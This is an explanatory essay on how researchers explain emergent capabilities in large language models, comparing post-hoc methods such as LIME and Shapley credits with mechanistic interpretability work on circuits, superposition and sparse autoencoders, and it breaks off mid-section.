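# Explaining emergent capabilities in AI systems and the processing behind them

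## What emergent capabilities are, and what there is to explain

An emergent capability is an ability that larger or later versions of an AI system have, that smaller or earlier versions lack, and that the performance of those versions gave no reason to expect. Researchers use the term mostly for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody programmed these models with rules for adding numbers or answering questions in Persian, yet they can do both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

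A programmer can find out how ordinary software works, such as how a calculator adds, by reading its code. The closest equivalent to code in a language model is a list of billions of numbers. Researchers disagree about whether explaining the model's capabilities requires deciphering those numbers or whether a good account of its outputs is enough.

### How a language model runs and learns

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. After "36 + 59 =", a competent model puts almost all the probability on "95".

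Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Any number that the network computes while processing an input is an activation. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from some positions in the text to others, so that a head at work on the "=" sign can bring over something about the "36" and the "59" before it. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, consist of simple units called neurons and transform the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their results to the running list and do not overwrite it. If A is what the attention heads of a layer contribute and M what its MLP contributes, then:

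state after layer *n* = token representation + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

This is why a researcher can ask how much one component added to an answer. But the terms are not independent, because later components process the output of earlier ones.

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what each component does with the activations. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations are new each time. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

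Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes the loss, −log *p*. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this with the next stretch. The text includes sums, so a network that can work them out has a lower loss, even though the program doesn't treat arithmetic differently from anything else in the text.

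Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to see when an ability appeared. Developers also set a random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks, so researchers can compare them to see whether the ability appeared in one run by chance.

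### The 2022 definition

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as developers add computation, over more than seven orders of magnitude. Some abilities did not seem to follow this curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of such cases from earlier work. They called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, which is the definition most later authors use. They wrote that extrapolating from the smaller models alone therefore could not have predicted the ability. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Wei and colleagues called this change a phase transition, a term from physics.

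*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) separates the definition into two parts, sharpness and unpredictability, though it argues that emergence is largely an artefact of how researchers score models' answers. An ability is sharp if it goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictable if it appears at a scale nobody foresaw. An ability could have either property without the other, because someone who knows where the threshold lies can predict a sudden jump, while even a slow rise can surprise everyone.

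Addition is the standard example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 and smaller versions of it on 2,000 random problems of each type, with some solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. The full model got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit additions right and less than 10% of anything harder. In Wei and colleagues' list, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. The thresholds on that list therefore mark the size at which scores start to rise from near zero, even if the model is still unreliable at that size.

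A better example of unpredictability is Word in Context, a language test in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when the prompt included one solved example. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected the design of the network or its training objective, and proposed a different architecture as the remedy. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what their model lacked.

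The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice as large, did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. Thresholds have fallen a long way since. In *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), four freely available models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters scored from 98.5% to 100% on three-digit addition, though the sums involved no carrying. Leading models have long since mastered the abilities on the 2022 lists, and models of 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. The old examples remain useful because researchers have studied them closely.

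Not everyone accepts the 2022 definition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) found that it is the most common one in academic work, but that "emergent" is also used more loosely for anything a model picks up from predicting text. The survey also describes a stricter standard from David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that a jump on a graph is not enough. They require the network to have reorganised internally, so that one can predict its behaviour from a simpler description of its workings, without reference to individual weights. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and judge that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it.

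The stricter standard is a good goal, but under it researchers can establish that an ability is emergent only after they have explained the model. The behavioural definition lets them identify the abilities first and then investigate the causes. It also extends easily from model size to training time, since researchers can compare earlier and later checkpoints of one model instead of smaller and larger models.

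### Four things one may want explained

Suppose a model completes "36 + 59 =" with "95" and someone asks for an explanation. The request is ambiguous in at least four ways.

The person may want to know about this single output. A fair answer is that the prompt contained 36, 59 and a plus sign, and that the model would have written 94 if the second number had been 58. That explains this output but leaves open whether the same model can add 47 and 38.

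We can also ask about the ability behind many outputs, including why the model gets nearly all such sums right and which ones it gets wrong. The explanation then has to cover more than individual sums. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a large network to store as a table, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues looked for signs of such a table by searching GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, and found 17 of them. Their search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed others, such as those in a printed table. But they also noticed that the wrong answers often came from a failure to carry the one, which is easier to explain as a faulty calculation than as an error in a lookup table.

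We also need to explain how the ability appeared. This means explaining why the 13-billion-parameter model solves two-digit sums half the time and the 175-billion-parameter model always does, and when in training the larger model began to succeed. The explanation involves model size, data and the course of training, and requires evidence from several models or checkpoints. It may reveal little about how the finished network works, because the network may now produce the ability differently from when it first learned it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same.

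The last thing to explain is the processing behind the ability: which activations carry the two numbers, which heads combine them, and what the network computes on the way to 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gave an explanation of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In that model, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Two networks can give the same answer to every input and compute it in quite different ways, so a list of right and wrong answers could not have revealed these pathways.

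Researchers often describe such processing as a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that carry out one identifiable task. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work on circuits. In one, researchers look for the parts that suffice for a whole capability, represented by a set of test questions. In the other, they trace how the network answered one particular prompt. Even a fully correct trace of how it computed 36 + 59 may not hold for a different sum.

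### Explaining from outside and from inside

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a finished model gave an output, produced afterwards and usually without reference to the model's internal steps. Examples include scores that rank the words of a prompt by their influence on the answer, and the model's own statement, when a user asks, that it added the units and carried the one. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts of a model and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output. Researchers usually work this out afterwards too, so timing doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to deal with the model's internals and to support its causal claims by intervening on them. A correlation between an activation and an answer is not enough.

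Baeumel and colleagues tried such an intervention on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They proposed that the model uses separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of a sum. To test this, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the activations of a single group with those from another sum. In their illustration, the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578, and the units neurons receive the values they had for 261 + 512 = 773. The model then writes 573, which has the hundreds and tens of the first answer and the units of the second. Over 200 pairs of additions, the swap changed the answer in exactly the predicted way 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. These large effects on the right digits are good evidence that the groups matter, but in many cases the model did not give the predicted answer.

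Explanations made from outside a model are weak on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. They are easy to produce, anyone can read them, and they work on models whose weights are secret, but they can be plausible without being true. Barez and colleagues report that different methods for scoring the influence of inputs can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Scores that stay the same when the parameters change cannot describe how a particular network works.

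Explanations based on a model's internals address the processing directly, but they are laborious and incomplete. An analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token rather than a long reply. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation in Claude, and that people needed hours to understand the results for prompts of a few tens of words.

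Researchers hold five main views on how to explain emergent capabilities. Some think we can explain a model's outputs well enough for most purposes without examining its internals. Others insist that a good explanation requires reverse-engineering the trained network. A third group thinks we can understand a capability by finding out how the network learned it. A fourth would rather build models that are interpretable from the start than decipher ones that weren't designed to be. Finally, some researchers who study model internals now think that a complete account of the mechanism is the wrong goal, and seek only as much understanding as a given task requires.

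Which of these is most convincing depends on three disputed questions: whether capabilities really appear suddenly and whether anyone can predict their arrival; whether explanations of a model's outputs match the processing inside it; and how much of a large model researchers have explained so far.

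## The view that outputs can be explained without opening the model

Most people who ask why an AI system gave an output are not interested in neural networks. A doctor wants to know why a program predicts that a patient has the flu, and a loan applicant wants to know why a bank's model turned them down. Defenders of post-hoc explanation argue that these people need to know the main factors behind the output, and that a description of the model's circuits would not help them.

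The flu example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which did much to popularise this approach. The hypothetical explanation is a short list, with sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows enough medicine to judge from this list whether the prediction makes sense. A list of thousands of contributing quantities would be more complete but too long for anyone to use.

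Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on who receives it, as Sokol and Flach (2021) argue in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They draw on the distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone who knows that flipping a switch lights a bulb has a functional understanding of the lamp. Someone with a structural understanding also knows that the switch closes a circuit, which heats the filament. This knowledge carries over to other electrical devices, but people can use a lamp without it.

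Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it may have little practical effect before then. BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. To do that, a rejected applicant has to know which facts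 counted against them.

Many post-hoc methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a company can use the same method to compare rival models of different designs and keep using it when the designs change.

### Four ways to explain an output

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, by a formula simple enough to read. The program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, runs the model on every copy and records the probability that comes out. Finally it looks for a short formula that reproduces these probabilities:

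predicted probability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

Each *z* is 1 if a given word is present in the copy and 0 if it is not, and *K* is the largest number of words that the user wants to see. The program chooses the weights *w* that minimise the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by exp(−D²/σ²) so that close copies count for more. Here *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The weights are the explanation, and a weight of 0.2 on a word means that, near this input, deleting the word lowers the probability by about 0.2.

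Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that, for one post, the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the program had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help with other texts. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reports that another classifier, which scored 92.4% on the same task, would also fail on real documents for this reason. This is the best evidence for post-hoc explanation in practice, because the list of words made it easy to see a flaw that was hard to find in the accuracy score or the raw data.

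Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to have local fidelity, which means that the formula gives about the same outputs as the model for inputs similar to the one being explained. They can measure this because the program has the model's output for every altered copy. Local fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because a formula can reproduce a model's outputs without sharing any of its internal steps.

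SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for an output among the features of the input, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. (A feature here is a part of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income, not a pattern inside the network.) Suppose a model with two input features, A and B, gives a score of 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. Together the features raise the score by 50. How much each one raises it depends on which we add first, so Shapley's rule credits each feature with its average effect over all possible orders.

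| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The credits of 30 and 20 add up to the 50 to be explained. Shapley proved that no other rule guarantees this while also giving equal credit to interchangeable features, giving none to features that never change the score, and ensuring that when two scores are added, each feature's credits are added too. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations to score, which is over a million for 20 features, so the software usually estimates the credits from a sample. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the method also needs a way to represent a "missing" feature. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other inputs and average the results, but the credits then depend partly on how the gap is filled.

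The credits may not show how the features work together. In the example, A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, and the remaining 20 appears only when both are present. A second model could score 10 with neither feature, 40 with A, 30 with B and 60 with both. In that model, A always adds 30 and B always adds 20, so they do not interact. Shapley's rule credits A with 30 and B with 20 in both models.

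Explanations also credit whatever inputs the model uses, even if those inputs don't cause the outcome it predicts. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a model that predicts loan defaults and uses age only to correct other figures that vary with age. An explanation may then list age as important even though age has no direct relation to default.

Saliency maps are the usual method for images. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a version in which a program covers one portion of the image at a time, runs the model again and records how far the output changes. It then colours the image to highlight the most influential regions. Other versions calculate how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, which is faster but requires access to the weights. Researchers who tested whether such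 maps are faithful got mixed results. Even an accurate map may be of little use. Afroogh and colleagues mention radiologists who have found a lesion in a mammogram and must decide whether to biopsy it. A good saliency map highlights the lesion, which they have already seen.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been €4,000 higher". A program finds one by searching for inputs that are as close as possible to the original but lead to a different result. There are usually many, and some are useless to the person concerned because they require an impossible change, such as becoming ten years younger. Anyone with access to the model can confirm a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, which is an advantage over LIME's formula and Shapley credits. However,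 a counterfactual describes only a narrow part of the model's behaviour.

### Understanding from an approximation

LIME's formula is not literally true of the model, so it may not be able to explain anything. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Chemists once accepted the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, but the theory does not explain fire, because phlogiston does not exist.

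Páez argues that this standard is wrong for machine learning and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. Understanding can rest on statements that are partly false. A subway map misrepresents the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it shows the right lines, stations and interchanges, and passengers understand the network better with it than with an exact plan. An engineer can work out why a bridge collapsed using Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase for such models, "true enough", which means close enough to the facts for a particular purpose. On this pragmatic account, a simplified model of an AI system has to fit the original well, come with a clear statement of where it fails, and be understandable to the people who will use it.

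Páez held that a true causal explanation of a neural network was impossible in principle, because nobody could trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. That premise now looks too strong. Researchers have since traced some of these paths, as Baeumel and colleagues did when they swapped the neurons that handle one digit of a sum. The rest of the argument still holds, because even if a true account exists, a doctor may be better off with a simpler, approximate one.

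Páez, however, only partly agrees with those who would leave the model closed. Páez writes that people who know only which outputs go with which inputs trust the model like an oracle. They cannot tell whether it has found patterns that will hold for new data, and after a harmful decision they cannot establish who was at fault. Páez therefore prefers stand-in models that show how the whole system behaves, such as decision trees, to methods that only report what happens when an input changes. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because a developer can build a stand-in decision tree using only the original model's inputs and outputs, and LIME's formula is itself a stand-in model for a small neighbourhood of inputs.

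### Checking an output instead of explaining it

Some outputs need no explanation because people can check them. If a model answers that 391 is 17 times 23, anyone can check by multiplying. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades, and many of the proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but they can then accept the result without knowing how the model found it.

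Afroogh and colleagues want to extend this attitude to outputs that no program can check. They argue that AI developers should stop producing post-hoc explanations of black boxes for the public and instead have experts verify the outputs by testing them against established knowledge and actual outcomes. They compare this to medicine, where doctors have prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Patients rely on their doctors and pharmacists. For AI, Afroogh and colleagues propose expert review panels, standard tests for each field, certificates of performance, and records of accuracy in different settings. For systems in which several language models call tools and one another, they recommend tamper-proof logs, since an explanation after the event is likely to oversimplify what happened.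 They support research on model internals as science, but don't think safe use has to wait for it.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can do harm. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, using a biased AI system that gave explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. In other work, people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones. These results count against the claim that explanations help users judge when to trust a model, though a developer looking for faults may still find them useful.

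Afroogh and colleagues also make a logical objection. LIME explains one model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would not be a black box and would need no explanation. If the match is incomplete, they argue, someone needs a third model to explain how the other two are related, then a fourth, and so on. But this regress doesn't follow, because LIME's users can measure how well the simpler model fits the original, just as passengers can check a subway map against the railway without a second map. The objection does establish that an approximation leaves something out. Páez accepts this, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from it that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

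Verification can also mislead. The newsgroup program scored 94% on a test, but the test posts had the same quirks as the training posts. An explanation revealed this problem. Tests on posts from elsewhere would have revealed it too, but only if someone had thought to run them. Some decisions are also hard to check. If a court keeps a person in prison on a model's advice, nobody will find out whether that person would have reoffended outside. Evidence of a model's overall accuracy doesn't help someone who wants to contest a decision either, because even a model that is right 95% of the time may have been wrong about them.

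### How far these methods reach an emergent capability

The methods discussed so far are used to explain single outputs. They are much less useful for explaining emergent capabilities.

In the "36 + 59 =" example, suppose that a model reads each digit separately and gives "95" a probability of nearly 100% when all four digits are present, but almost none when any digit is missing. Shapley's rule then correctly assigns a quarter of the credit to each digit, since all four matter. But the credits would be the same whether the model looked up the answer in a stored table, added column by column and carried the one, or used the two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

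Attribution is more informative when it is computed separately for each digit of the answer. The final 5 depends only on the 6 and the 9, while the 9 before it depends on all four input digits, because the 6 and the 9 produce a carry. An attribution method could show this, but it is a fact about addition and holds for any model that adds correctly, whatever its procedure. Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation, because a complete set of them, covering every change to the two numbers, is an addition table.

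LIME also has difficulty with arithmetic. Its formula adds up separate contributions, but no digit in a sum helps produce the right answer unless all the others are present. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful explanation of this form when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They also pointed out that the presence or absence of parts cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro". For text, their version of LIME records which words occur but not their order, so it cannot distinguish "59 − 36" from "36 − 59".

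None of the four methods explains why a smaller model lacked the ability. They all vary the input and keep the model fixed, but when GPT-3 and its 13-billion-parameter version are given the same sum, only the model differs. A researcher could compare the credits in the two models. If the smaller one gave no weight to the units digits in the sums it got wrong, that would be a useful clue about where it failed, but it would not explain why training had not corrected the fault at that size. Saying that a larger model would have answered correctly only restates the fact that needs explaining.

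Defenders of explanation from outside can reply that an ability is better studied through tests on many inputs than through a single output. Testers can vary the number of digits, the number of carries and the way the sum is written, and record where the model fails. The errors are often informative, as when GPT-3 failed to carry the one. Testers can also give the same questions to models of different sizes and to successive checkpoints to find out when each part of an ability appeared. Wei and colleagues' whole catalogue of emergent abilities is based on test scores. Someone deciding whether to let a model do the accounts may need only a reliable record of where it succeeds and fails. Afroogh and colleagues similarly propose replacing the black box with a "behavioral box", whose outputs experts can observe and verify.

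Another argument is that researchers must map what a network can and cannot do before they open it. Sokol and Flach recall the vision researcher David Marr's view that we cannot understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of their shape. Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Similarly, researchers who open a network without knowing which sums it gets right and which it gets wrong have little idea what to look for.

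How much a map of inputs to outputs can establish depends on the ability. A computer can test a model on all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, which leaves nothing to infer about three-digit addition, at least in that format. But there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and there is no list of all possible inputs for summarising a report or planning an experiment, so testers have to generalise from a sample. Páez objects that trying out inputs gives such generalisations only a very weak basis, and that reliable answers to "what if" questions require some knowledge of how the model works. This seems too pessimistic about well-designed tests, which can deliberately include unusual cases, but it is right about the cases nobody thought to include. For example, two models may agree on every sum in a test, one by carrying correctly and the other by using learned shortcuts that happen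 to work for numbers of that length. Their scores would be identical until someone tried longer numbers.

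## The view that the trained network must be reverse-engineered

If two models give the same answer to every sum in a test but add in different ways, the difference lies in their weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, want to find such differences in the weights. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), their goal is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an outline of a program written for people to read.

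Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, names Chris Olah, who helped found the company, as one of the first to pursue this goal systematically. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah points out that people can train a network to recognise images or translate texts but cannot directly write a program that does these things. He wants to know how the network does them. If an alien organism with these abilities landed on Earth, he says, biologists would fight over the right to study it.

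### A program without its source code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a trained network to software whose source code is missing. Programmers write software in a language that people can read, and a compiler turns it into binary instructions for a processor. Reverse engineers work out what the program does from the instructions alone. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the contents of memory.

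This comparison suggests a way around the limits of testing. Ordinary software has as many possible inputs as a network, yet reverse engineers often understand it, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are such a description too. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, far fewer than the texts it might receive, and someone who understood them would not have to generalise from a sample of inputs. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and warns against hoping for short answers.

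Knowing how developers designed a network does little to explain its emergent capabilities. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that training gives the parts of a network specialised roles that its programmers do not usually anticipate. GPT-3 and its 13-billion-parameter version have the same general design and training objective, and neither contains code for addition, so we cannot learn from the design how the larger model adds 36 and 59. If the ability is new, the structure that produces it is also new, and an explanation has to describe that structure.

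Kästner and Crook recommend studying large networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a function down into smaller ones, look for the parts that perform each one, and check their account by putting the pieces back together. Kästner and Crook accept that LIME and counterfactual explanations answer narrow questions well, but argue that even many such answers together do not explain how the system works.

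Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map would highlight the label, which shows that CLIP relied on it but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and writing. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one of them responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Once we know this, the mistake is easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have foreseen it. That goes a little far, since a tester who thought of writing words on objects would have noticed the problem, but knowing about these neurons gives the tester a reason to try it.

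Olah and colleagues carried out a fuller investigation of this kind on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back through five layers to the input. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To check whether the neurons had merely learned a set of particular curved objects, the researchers tested them with artificial curves, and found that changing the colour or fill made no difference. One of the researchers also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

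Rebuilding a part from a description is strong evidence that the description is right. However, the largest circuit that Olah could claim to understand carefully in 2021 had 50,000 parameters, when language models already had hundreds of billions. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers do not have to examine parameters one by one, because the same patterns recur many times in a network, and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. They also answer the objection that biologists still cannot explain the brain by pointing out that researchers know every weight of an artificial network and can repeat any experiment on it exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. These advantages make the experiments easier, but not necessarily the interpretation of the results.

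### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that succeeds on unseen inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and that these now exist as structure inside it. On this view, the network's computation, described in terms of that structure, explains its output. Researchers therefore have something definite to discover, and an explanation can be right or wrong about it.

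Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. LIME's local fidelity is a form of behavioural faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, which is a stricter requirement than "faithfulness" usually implies.

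They borrow from the philosophy of science to argue that there is such structure to find. Many philosophers believe in electrons because the success of physics would otherwise be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new inputs would similarly be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. The argument makes it likely that some structure exists, but leaves open whether that structure is simple. A network might succeed through thousands of overlapping rules of thumb, each of them real, that no short description can sum up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

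They count an explanation as mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it explains the neural network itself and not the software around it.
- Ontic: the things it refers to really exist inside the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the causes step by step from the input to the output, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

A model-level explanation excludes the software that picks each token, gives the model a calculator or connects it to other models. If a system can solve a problem only by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by using tools, an explanation of one step inside the network leaves out much of how the system succeeds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit, and note that a group of interacting models may have properties that studying a single member would not reveal. Many of the most impressive results of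 2026 came from systems that rely on long reasoning, tools or several models.

They illustrate the ontic condition with an imagined person who explains a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. The steps follow one another, but the explanation fails the condition because there is no aether. LIME's formula also fails it, since the formula's weights need not correspond to anything in the network.

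An explanation can also refer only to real things without describing a mechanism. For example, we can explain why a heated metal rod expands by citing the law that all metals expand when heated. A mechanistic explanation would add that heat makes the atoms vibrate more strongly, which pushes them further apart and lengthens the rod.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, takes from the philosopher Karl Popper the requirement that an explanation make testable predictions. An explanation of how a model adds would fail this requirement if it fit any answer the model might give. Baeumel and colleagues' account, in which separate neurons handle units, tens and hundreds, meets the requirement because it predicted which digit would change after a swap, and that prediction could have been wrong.

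These conditions do not guarantee a useful explanation. A record of every multiplication the network performs on "36 + 59 =" is accurate, refers only to real numbers in the network and has no gaps, but reading it would not help anyone understand addition better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that also compress the details, as an equation for a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires more detail than nudging its behaviour.

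This approach assumes that people can understand what networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption "explanatory optimism" and present it as a conjecture. If networks rely heavily on concepts that no human could grasp, reverse-engineering them will fail. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts when they lacked the right ones. The history of science supports their view, but it can't show that scientists will also manage this for systems that outperform people at science.

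### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reverse engineers of ordinary software have to divide the memory into variables and find out what each one stands for. An instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 means little unless we know what *x* and *y* represent. Olah argues that the same holds for networks. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so we can interpret it only if we know what both activations represent.

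Neurons are the obvious candidates for variables, and some, like the curve detectors, have a clear meaning. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Reading such a network neuron by neuron is like reading a computer's memory when each byte holds pieces of different variables.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature in this sense is a pattern of activations that stands for one recognisable property, such as "this text is about Texas". Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and three features to represent. Training could give each feature its own direction:

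A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adds the results and ignores a negative total. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so the network detects only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the network detects each feature at about half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects nothing.

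Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are present at once. It suits language, because most sentences have nothing to do with Texas, poetry or addition. It also explains polysemantic neurons. In the example, all three features affect the first neuron, so its activation has no single meaning. Researchers still dispute how well the hypothesis describes large models.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

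If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that does this by expressing the activations of the model under study as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, including vision research from the 1990s.

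The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder takes the model's activations *x* and gives each of *N* features a strength, which is zero for most of them. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to produce an imitation of the activations, *x̂*. In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a_N*)

where *a*₁ to *a_N* are the strengths. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the imitation. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features. Developers choose λ to balance them. If it is too low, too many features are active for a person to interpret, and if it is too high, the imitation becomes poor. They also fix the length of the directions, since the program could otherwise evade the penalty by using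 long directions and tiny strengths.

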